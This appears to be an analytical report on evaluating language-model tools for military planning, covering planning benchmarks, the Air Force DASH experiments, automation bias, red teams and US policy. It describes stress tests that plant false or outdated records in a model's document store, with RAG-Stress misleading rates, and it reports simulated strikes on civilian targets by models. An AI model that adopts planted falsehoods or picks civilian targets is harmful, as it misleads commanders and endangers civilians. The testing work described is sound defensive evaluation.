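Planners at US Forces Japan noticed that their doctrine did not fit the headquarters' work, which covers military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how he and other planners there used language models for a campaign plan. They worked mainly on classified networks with Claude Sonnet inside Maven, and also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers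 models from several companies.

The planners used the models to define the command's roles, missions and functions. The models produced several frames. Each organised the tasks neatly and could be defended, but each failed in a different place, usually because it ranked one role above another that was equally important. Since a new frame took little effort to produce, the planners could generate competing ones and see where each failed. They eventually advised the commander to choose none of them and to accept that the headquarters has three roles, each with its own missions.

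AI helped here because the planners compared the frames and looked for faults in them. A staff that had asked for one frame would have received a tidy document with no sign of the problem. Denzel writes that he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. He recommends that staffs show the commander each frame with an analysis of where it fails.

This is one planner's account of his own team's work. Denzel does not report how many frames the models produced or how the team would have done without them. He also holds that the commander must choose between competing aims and that data cannot settle the choice, so the case does not show whether comparing plans reveals factual errors.

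Comparing the plans would probably not reveal an error they share. If three plans for the landing all use the attaché's figure, they may disagree about everything except the port. Consistency within a plan doesn't protect against such an error either. In the port example, the course of action and the logistics table agree because the supply officer copied one from the other.

### What military tests have measured

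Most published tests of AI in military planning measure the overall quality of its output. The main tests do not isolate the effect of several inputs sharing one origin, though some of their results are relevant to it.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them propose courses of action for 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with the names removed. Three language models scored the answers with a checklist covering choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84 out of 1, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored lowest, at 0.17.

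When the researchers then removed 40 per cent of the sentences, Claude's score fell to 0.74. When they instead replaced 40 per cent of the tactical data with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, it fell to 0.48. Both changes removed a roughly similar share of the true information, so the false reports seem to have done much more harm than the gaps. Models tended to choose one version and ignore the contradiction. An officer who read only the resulting plan would not learn that the sources disagreed.

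WARBENCH measures how well models handle contradictions and gaps. It does not test what happens when several documents repeat the same false figure, so it does not measure whether models detect that sources depend on one another.

The test is itself vulnerable to shared errors, because all three judges were among the nine models tested. Li and colleagues also used another DeepSeek model to resolve conflicts between historical sources when they wrote the scenarios. If the models share a mistaken standard for good plans, the judges may give high scores to plans that meet it. When using the experts' checklists, the three judges matched human experts on 85 to 93 per cent of a sample of 27 scenarios, but this check covered violations of the law of war, not the quality of the plans.

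Every model scored higher on wars between states than on civil wars, insurgencies or hybrid conflicts. Claude scored 0.93 on wars between states and 0.75 on hybrid conflicts. The researchers suspect that training data contain more about formal doctrine and well-documented wars between states. If they are right, the models apply a frame from their training to conflicts it does not fit, even when the prompt does not mention a centre of gravity.

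The October 2025 benchmark *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested for another built-in assumption by checking whether a model chooses different targets in different parts of the world. It used 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each crisis, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The scenario stayed the same except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

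| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

The setting had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets, but it did affect strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations. Gemini chose 82 per cent more of these in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the test could have missed smaller differences.

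Because Drinkall changed only the region, the difference must come from what the model associates with the region's name. The test isolates one kind of learned assumption. It does not test dependence on narrow sources, because it does not simulate uncertain information or vary the documents a model receives. It also shows that a staff takes on some of the model's tendencies when it chooses a model, before anyone writes a prompt.

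*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about twenty models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, with the correct answers taken from doctrine. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. The models were better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values or judging whether an attack was proportionate.

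Each ARMOR question rests on one official document so that it has only one right answer. This is sensible for testing whether a model knows the rules, but a model that repeats a rule gets full marks even if the rule suits the situation badly. A high score shows that a model has learned the staff's frame. It does not measure how the model would handle dependent sources or whether it would notice that the frame does not fit.

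### AI against human staffs in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without AI, according to the U.S. Air Force's press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The release also says the tools were about as accurate as people. A general was more cautious, telling reporters that people would still have to make sure all the plans were viable (Breaking Defense, 2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also contrasts his remarks with the enthusiasm of the press release.

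The Air Force says that a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, so at least two-thirds of the invalid ones had a common cause. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At that rate, a tool with this flaw would produce about 1,800 invalid solutions an hour, at least 1,200 of them because of the flaw. A commander who saw several hundred similar options might be reassured by their number, though all of them could contain the same mistake.

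The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools that drafted courses of action for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that description.

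Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains who judged the options, by what criteria, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. An option might have counted as viable because it obeyed the limits on fuel, time and weapons, or because an experienced officer thought it would work. The first standard would mainly test arithmetic, which computers do better than people.

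The comparison was also harder for the people than the headline suggests, because they were mostly trained for air operations and had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems that involved the sea, space or cyberspace as well. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, whose developers had converted all the briefing material into a form it could read. According to Breaking Defense, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

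Tools and people worked from the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets that included each weapon's chance of defeating a target. DASH therefore measured how well they used the information they were given, not whether they could detect errors in it. If a spreadsheet had overstated a missile's chances, the tools would have repeated the mistake in their plans. Those plans might still have counted as valid if the judges relied on the same spreadsheet.

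Real plans are hard to judge even after they have been carried out. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern. A planning tool can't build up a record of hits and misses as easily as an image classifier that reports tanks, because nobody sees how the rejected courses of action would have turned out. Pfaff argues that trust in such a tool then depends mostly on how well its advice fits the user's experience, which can reinforce the user's biases. For example, a plan built around a centre of gravity will seem convincing to an officer who was taught to look for one.

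### Automation bias, experience and time pressure

Automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will go back to the attaché's report. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

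If officers respond in the same way, a short introduction to AI could make a staff more credulous than no introduction. But the participants were members of the public, and the study measured their experience with AI, not with planning landings. A supply officer who has worked in ports might ask about the cranes even if she doesn't know how a language model works.

Professional experience does not remove the bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Some later remembered seeing other signs that confirmed an automated warning, although the simulator had shown none. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. A staff could apply this by naming an officer to answer for each important figure, not only for the plan as a whole.

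The operators in the third DASH experiment trusted the tools more as they used them, according to Henley. One described some of the output as "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Growing trust is reasonable if the tools keep performing well, but the operators had no reason during the experiment to doubt the briefing itself. They could therefore have learned to trust the tools' plans without learning when to question the information the tools were given.

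DASH deliberately put its participants under time pressure. The two accounts give no results for an unhurried group, so they do not show how the pressure affected people's judgement or willingness to check. But time pressure does limit how much people can check. If a plan contains 30 important figures and each takes ten minutes to trace, one officer needs five hours to trace them all. In one hour, she can trace six. Software that drafts the plan in a minute saves time that the staff could spend tracing the other 24, unless the commander makes the deadline earlier.

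### Listing assumptions and planning for their failure

Staffs can look for mistaken beliefs with a key assumptions check, in which they list what the plan takes for granted and ask why they believe each item and what would change if it were false. This could expose a shared belief, such as that the enemy has a single centre of gravity. But it will miss the port figure of 3,000 tonnes if everyone thinks it is a fact. A language model that drafts the list from the finished plan will probably miss it too, because the plan no longer mentions the cranes.

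The staff has a better chance of catching an error if it starts with the logistics table. For each number, an officer can ask whether the plan would fail if the true value were half as large. If so, she traces the figure to the person who observed it, which leads her back to the attaché's report and the idle crane.

RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps to prepare for the possibility that an assumption will fail. The staff identifies the assumptions its plan depends on and asks which could fail during the plan's life. It then chooses signposts that would warn of failure, actions that make failure less likely, and hedges that would limit the damage.

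For the port, the signpost could be a satellite picture that shows whether the second crane moves. The staff could send a repair team ahead to make failure less likely. As a hedge, they could keep the crane ship nearby or prepare to land 900 tonnes a day over a beach. These measures help even if nobody can settle the question in advance. The signpost must not depend on the original figure. An automatic alert that compares the table with the summary would never warn anyone, because both rely on that figure.

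There seems to be no controlled experiment on whether plans made this way turn out better, and one would be difficult to run because no two wars are alike. The method's logic is sound for assumptions the staff has identified, but its first step, like a key assumptions check, can miss assumptions the staff doesn't realize it is making.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop people from collecting only evidence that supports their favourite explanation. Users write the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each item fits each explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

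Copies can mislead this method as well. Suppose one hypothesis is that the port can unload 3,000 tonnes a day and the other is that it can unload only 1,500. The lower figure gets three marks against it, one each from the summary, the course of action and the logistics table. An analyst who had merged the three by evidence root would have only one report, which fits either figure because it mentions that a crane was idle.

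Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. One group of intelligence analysts had recently learned the method and used it to judge probabilities, while a second group had no training in it and used no set method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were a little more accurate. This result comes from only one task, but it is awkward because many agencies teach the method. The method might still help analysts consider explanations they would otherwise have ignored.

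A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. A planning staff should not expect as large an improvement if its officers have all read the same summary, because averaging does not remove an error they share.

### Red teams that use the same model

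A red team attacks a plan from the point of view of the enemy or a sceptic. The evidence for using one is mostly examples, and it is hard to know how those plans would have fared without it. Laboratory research suggests that the choice of people matters. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than someone told to play devil's advocate. A language model prompted to criticise the plan resembles the assigned devil's advocate more than the sincere dissenter, though the experiment did not involve machines.

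Suppose the staff gives this job to the model that helped write the landing plan. It may generate dozens of useful objections, such as that the enemy could mine the harbour, fire missiles at the quay or block the road inland. None is likely to concern the crane, because the model's inputs are the plan and the summary, and neither mentions the crane. The commander may then approve the plan with more confidence than before, because it has withstood a long list of criticisms.

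A model from another company might catch some mistakes that come from the first model's training, although different models often make the same ones. It would not help with the crane if it were given the same summary. The original model might find the problem if the staff gave it the attaché's report and asked which of his conditions the plan had left out. When the error is in the documents, the staff should therefore change what the red team reads before changing the model.

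The choice of model matters more when the belief is about how the enemy fights. In Drinkall's simulations, one model generated the moves of all six countries. A staff that war-games in this way tests its plan against an enemy whose moves come from the same model as its own advice. If the model wrongly predicts that every army will defend its ports, the staff will plan for that defence, the simulated enemy will mount it, and the war game will seem to confirm the plan. A person who has studied the enemy's doctrine could play the other side differently. To check the belief about the crane, the red team needs only someone who can telephone the harbour or, if a call would give the plan away, a new satellite picture.

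## How to test a system for dependence before it is used

A red team usually examines a single plan, often shortly before the commander approves it. An evaluator who gets the software weeks earlier can look for the same weaknesses by changing the documents or the question and recording whether the recommendation changes. Five tests cover most of the ways one error can reach several outputs.

| Test | What the evaluator does | What to record | What it can miss |
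|---|---|---|---|
| Source removal | Takes out every document from one evidence root | How often the recommendation changes | Two roots that share a mistake |
| Replacement | Corrects or falsifies a record | How often the answer follows the record, and whether the system reports a conflict | Errors nobody thought to insert |
| Outdated records | Adds old records of sites that have since changed | Share of old records flagged, and of current ones flagged by mistake | Kinds of change absent from the sample |
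| Languages | Asks the same question in several languages | How often the recommendation changes, beyond ordinary variation | A slant present in every language |
| Model comparison | Gives candidate models questions with known answers | How often two models give the same wrong answer | Errors on other kinds of question |

A staff can run these tests on software it has bought, because none of them requires access to the model's internals. The evaluator does need a copy of the document store that she can alter.

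### Twelve documents on one bridge

Suppose the brigade in the river example asks its system where the tanks should cross. The store has twelve documents about the bridge, and they trace back to three evidence roots.

| Evidence root | Documents | What they state |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's database entry | 8 | The bridge carries seventy tonnes |
| This morning's drone photograph | 3 | The bridge is standing |
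| An engineer's measurement | 1 | The bridge carries seventeen tonnes |

The system recommends the bridge. The evaluator then removes twelve documents one at a time, repeating the question after each removal and putting the document back before removing the next. Each time, at least seven copies of the seventy-tonne figure remain and the system still recommends the bridge, so on this evidence the recommendation looks very robust.

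She then removes whole roots, each an original source together with everything based on it. The system still recommends the bridge when she removes the photograph and the two documents based on it, and also when she removes the engineer's measurement. The choice of route depends on the clerk's single entry, because when she removes it and its seven copies, the only capacity figure left is seventeen tonnes and the system recommends pontoons upstream.

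The staff learn from the test which record to trace and where an engineer's visit could change the plan. The test does not prove that the line is wrong, because the route would depend on the figure just as much if the clerk had typed it correctly.

The evaluator has to remove the documents from the store before the search runs. If she deletes only the five passages that the model received, the search software will replace them with the next best matches, which may include the other three copies. She must also remove saved answers and summaries that contain the figure. The result also depends on how she groups the documents by origin. If she files one copy under "unknown origin" and leaves it in the store, the seventy-tonne figure will remain and the route may not change. A cautious evaluator would repeat each removal with all documents of unknown origin removed as well.

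Removing all twelve documents is also a useful test. If the system still recommends the bridge for tanks, the recommendation must come from the model's training, the wording of the question or some document she missed. A good system would report that it cannot determine what the bridge can carry.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer means little. Suppose the evaluator asks 20 times under each condition. If the system recommends the bridge 18 times with the full store and 3 times without the clerk's root, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from 18 to 15 could easily be.

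Removing one root at a time will miss an error that two roots share. If two engineers calculated the bridge's strength from the same faulty table, removing either report leaves the same error in the other. Removing roots in pairs would catch this, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 with three roots to 190 with twenty. At twenty runs per pair, 190 pairs require 3,800 runs. The evaluator could test only the pairs that support the same critical figure.

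### Tracing an answer to its sources

Attribution methods try to measure how much each document contributed to an answer. Citations are a poor guide to this, because a model can cite a document that made no difference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, had a language model judge a source's influence using six measures, including how accurately the answer credits the source and how much the source dominates the answer. They built the method for website owners who want AI search engines to use their articles.

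In their tests, adding quotations to an article raised its average dominance score from 4.9 to 6.0, so the way a document is written may affect how much it shapes the answer a staff receives. But these scores are a judge's opinions. If two documents contain the same figure, a judge comparing them with the answer can see that both match but cannot tell which one the model relied on.

Removing roots at random measures their influence more directly. In each run, the evaluator leaves out each root with a probability of one half. She then compares the runs that included a given root with those that did not. With 100 runs, she can estimate a root's effect on the frequency of a recommendation to within about 20 percentage points, which is imprecise but good enough to find a root that determines the recommendation.

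The same procedure fails if she removes documents instead of roots. Suppose any one of the eight copies of the seventy-tonne figure is enough for the system to send the tanks over the bridge. On average, only one run in 256 will remove all eight, so 100 runs have about a one-in-three chance of including such a run. Each copy will seem to have almost no influence, although together they determine the route.

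Tracing an answer to training data is much harder. The direct method is to retrain the model without a source and compare the answers, which requires a new training run for every source. Researchers did the reverse when they trained copies of Llama on additional text from Chinese state media. Methods that need less computation estimate how much a training document shifted the model's internal numbers, but they require the model and its training data, which a customer rarely gets. Checking such an estimate also requires retraining, which is practical mainly for small models. A staff can at least ask its questions with no documents in the store, which will show what the model learned in training but not from which sources.

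An evaluator can check the accuracy of any scoring method on the system being tested by removing the roots with the highest scores. If the answers stay the same, the scores are not measuring influence.

### Replacing a record

A replacement test shows whether the system can handle a correction or a falsehood. The evaluator might change the clerk's entry to seventeen tonnes and leave the seven copies as they are. A good system would then recommend another route, or at least report that its sources disagree. If it still recommends the bridge because seven documents list seventy tonnes, correcting the database will not change the plan.

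She should also replace true records with false ones. She could follow the method of Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *RAG-Stress*. They asked fifteen AI systems general-knowledge questions without any documents and noted which questions each system got right. They then supplied a passage with one statement altered to support a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is the share of a system's initially correct answers that it changed to the planted wrong one.

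The researchers tried two instructions. One was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let a system rely on its own knowledge when that knowledge conflicted with the documents. The average misleading rates on TriviaQA, a standard set of quiz questions, were as follows.

| Systems | Told to put documents first | Allowed to use own knowledge |
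|---|---|---|
| Seven models offered as online services, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 10% |
| Four small open models | 37% | 25% |
| Four models trained to search for information | 48% | 38% |

The search-trained models abandoned correct answers most often, which is worrying because a staff might choose such a model to work with its stored documents. The groups are not strictly comparable because each system was scored only on the questions it had already answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues also supplied the passages, so the figures do not include search errors.

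Telling the models to put the documents first had little apparent benefit. With unaltered passages, the instruction changed each group's average accuracy on TriviaQA by half a percentage point or less. In a separate check of 500 questions on two small models, Zhou and colleagues found that it raised the misleading rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points and did not clearly improve answers to questions the models had originally got wrong. A staff that tells its model always to trust the official database may therefore get more of the database's errors without a measurable gain elsewhere.

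Military questions could produce higher misleading rates. The systems in this study could already answer the questions correctly, so they had a basis for rejecting the false passage. A model whose training included nothing about a small bridge in Iran or Ukraine can only follow its documents or decline to answer. Zhou and colleagues also altered a single statement for each question and did not vary the number of copies. An evaluator could add one, three or eight copies of the false figure and see whether the misleading rate rises.

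The tester should also vary where the planted error appears in the text. Across all fifteen systems, with documents put first, the misleading rate was 37 per cent when the planted answer came near the end of the passage and 30 per cent when it came in the middle. A test that plants every error in the middle may therefore make the system look safer than it is.

### Planting outdated records

An evaluator tests for the kind of error behind the Minab strike by adding records that describe sites as they were years ago and counting how many of them the software flags.

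If the software's true miss rate is m, its chance of flagging all 100 outdated records is (1 − m)^100. That chance falls to 5 per cent when m is 2.95 per cent, so a perfect score would put the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the miss rate at about 3 per cent. At that miss rate, the software would have a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten dangerously outdated entries on a target list. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the evaluator would need 299 outdated records without a miss, and to lower it to 0.1 per cent, about 3,000. A single miss among 100 would raise the limit to 4.7 per cent.

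The calculation assumes that the 100 records are representative of the outdated records in real use, and that the software's misses are independent of one another. If the evaluator makes all 100 by changing the date in one template, the software may well catch all of them or none, so they amount to a single test.

The tester also has to count false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are outdated, and the software flags all 10 along with 10 per cent of the current ones. It will produce 109 alerts, 99 of them false. That many false alarms would give commanders more reason to bypass the alerts, as some reportedly did before the Minab strike.

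Invented false records may be easier to spot than real outdated ones. An evaluator who relabels a school as a barracks may forget to change the number of occupants, the map symbol or the street name. A real record of a former barracks was once true, so its fields are consistent with each other and with years of reports, budgets and photographs.

The evaluator is also likely to plant errors that the software can find. If she changes a site's record while a recent photograph of the site is available to the software, it can compare the two. Software that passed a hundred tests of this kind could still have missed the error in the Minab record, because the analyst's comment was not in the database.

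Six people checked 1,000 of the passages altered for RAG-Stress and found that 88 per cent met every standard. The rest had faults such as awkward wording, a trace of the correct answer or a statement that no longer clearly supported the wrong answer. A model could detect some of these faults without any knowledge of the subject.

A better source of test records is the database's own history of corrections. The evaluator can restore an entry to its state before a correction, give the software the images and reports available at the time, and see whether it flags the entry. This test still favours the software, because the history contains only errors that somebody found. Checking a random sample of current records against new observations would avoid that bias, but it would be expensive. If 1 per cent of records are outdated, finding 100 of them takes about 10,000 checks.

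### Changing the language and the model

To test whether a system's recommendations depend on the language of the question, a translator translates the same planning questions into several languages, and officers who do not know which language was used compare the recommendations. Suppose the English and Russian recommendations differ on 24 of 200 questions. If two runs in English differ on 10 of the 200, only about 14 of the 24 differences are likely to come from the change of language.

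The evaluator should run this test twice. In the first run, she gives the system the same documents whatever the language of the question, so any extra difference in its recommendations comes from the model or the translation. In the second, she lets the system search for its own documents. If its recommendations then differ much more, the search is probably retrieving different sources for each language, as happened when questions about Crimea drew on Russian or Ukrainian outlets.

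Asking different questions in each language makes the results hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues used medical examinations in English and Chinese. Under the documents-first instruction, Llama 3 adopted the planted answer on 42 per cent of the English questions and 49 per cent of the Chinese ones. Because the two examinations differ, the gap could come from Llama's weaker Chinese or from the questions.

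A model can give the same wrong answer in several languages, either because it has the same slant in all of them or because copies of one report exist in each. The evaluator therefore needs some questions whose answers the staff has established for itself.

She can use the same questions to choose a second model. Suppose the staff's present model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. Candidate A is wrong on 80 but repeats 50 of the present model's wrong answers, while candidate B is wrong on 110 and repeats 20. B is the better check on the present model, because an officer who investigates every disagreement will miss 20 of the present model's errors instead of 50.

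The evaluator can compare the candidates' counts of shared mistakes directly, because both faced the same questions. She would need to choose a null model if she wanted to explain why the models make the same mistakes. She needs a large test, because with 100 questions the expected overlaps would be 5 and 2, and chance could easily reverse their order. Old examination questions are a poor choice, since the models may have learned the answers in training. Recent observations that the staff has not published would be better.

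### What to do after a failed test

A failed test shows where the system is weak, and each remedy takes time or leaves some questions unanswered. The estimates below assume a database of 1,000 site records, 400 of them based on old observations, and staff who ask the system 1,000 questions. They also assume that checking a record or investigating a disagreement takes ten minutes and that a drone flight takes two hours.

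| Safeguard | Cost in time | Cost in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on records | 67 hours to recheck 400 records | 400 records do not count as fact until then |
| A required independent observation | 8 hours of flights for four critical figures | Figures that nobody can observe remain assumptions |
| Abstention when an answer has only one root | Staff must research the unanswered questions | 300 of 1,000 questions unanswered, if that many rest on one root |
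| A second model | 20 hours to investigate 120 disagreements | None, if both models answer everything |
| A second source | Days or months to arrange access | Only subjects the new source covers |

If a system fails a test with outdated records, the natural response is to give records expiry dates. These should be set from the last observation of the site, not from the last review of the entry. Expiry dates would not have caught the clerk's figure of seventy tonnes, which was already wrong when he typed it.

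An independent observation catches both kinds of error, but a staff cannot send a drone or an engineer to check everything. Source removal can shorten the list of figures to check. If a plan contains 30 important figures, and removing the source behind a figure changes the recommendation for only four of them, the staff should check those four first. This takes far fewer observations than checking all 30, provided that the removal test has not missed a dependence.

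Once the software can group documents by root, it is easy to make the system decline to answer when its evidence rests on only one. Suppose 100 of the system's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 60 of those are among the 300 that rest on one root. Withholding these 300 cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 5.7 per cent (40 of 700), but the staff also loses 240 correct answers. Officers with an hour left may then guess, and their guesses could be worse than the answers the system withheld. It might be safer to give these answers with a plain warning that each has a single source, though a hurried reader may skip it.

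A second model is quick to install and covers every question, and it helps if the first model failed the comparison of errors or the language test. It does almost nothing after a failed removal test if both models read the same eight copies. The money is then better spent on a second source, such as an ally's survey of the bridges or a different satellite company, as long as somebody confirms that the new source does not use the same database.

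The staff should then repeat the test that the system failed. They should also repeat the tests after every update to the model or the store, since either kind of update can introduce new dependence.

### What US rules require

The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy does not clearly require any of this for planning software. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". A program that drafts courses of action for a staff is not a weapon system in the ordinary sense. This supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways's claim, in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the directive leaves out decision-support systems. Target-ranking software built into a weapon could be harder to classify.

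In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version seems to have been publicly reported by late November, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity.

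Trump's memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing national security AI. The law firm Crowell's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, says the White House will review the methods before publication "where appropriate". The methods may therefore exist without being public, in which case outsiders could not tell whether they include a test for shared sources.

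Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the updated directive to cover decision support. They propose that one named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target, that operators review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that the military keep logs and carry out legal reviews. They also want more money for testing before the standard assessment framework required by the 2026 defence act is ready. Some tests would run on simulated "military ranges" that reproduce time pressure and the risk of escalation.

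Logs that record which documents the system retrieved would help more against dependence than extra reviews of the same entry, because an evaluator can later remove one original source and run the question again. Simulated ranges would be a good place to plant outdated records, because officers there work under time pressure and may ignore warnings they would heed in a quiet office.

CSET puts more of the responsibility on units and their commanders. It recommends that they set conditions for when and where a system may be used, train and formally qualify its operators, and certify their units regularly. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, who would document the system's faults and users' mistakes. Regular certification would be a good time to run these tests, because a system that passed in March may fail in June after an update. The officer's records would also give the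 evaluator real errors to plant.

Carrying out such proposals takes people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few for a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon encourages such monitoring in a non-binding 2021 memo. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to hire more.

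Congress has not settled the matter either. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve. A commander could meet a vague standard by carefully reading eight copies of the same report. The House passed its own version in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

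Two newer Pentagon rules come closer to what an evaluator needs, although officials wrote them for other purposes. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. Under it, buyers may ask a vendor how it trained and evaluated its model, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The answers could show whether two products share a base model or training data. But The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains that the White House memo behind the guidance does not apply to national security systems and only encourages agencies to follow it there. It is unclear whether the Pentagon will ask these questions about planning tools.

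The other rule took effect on 8 September and covers software that programmers write with AI. Development teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule does not cover plans that a staff drafts with AI. A similar record for each plan, with the evidence roots added, would let an evaluator rebuild the document store as it was when the staff drafted the plan and check whether the recommendation depended on a single entry.
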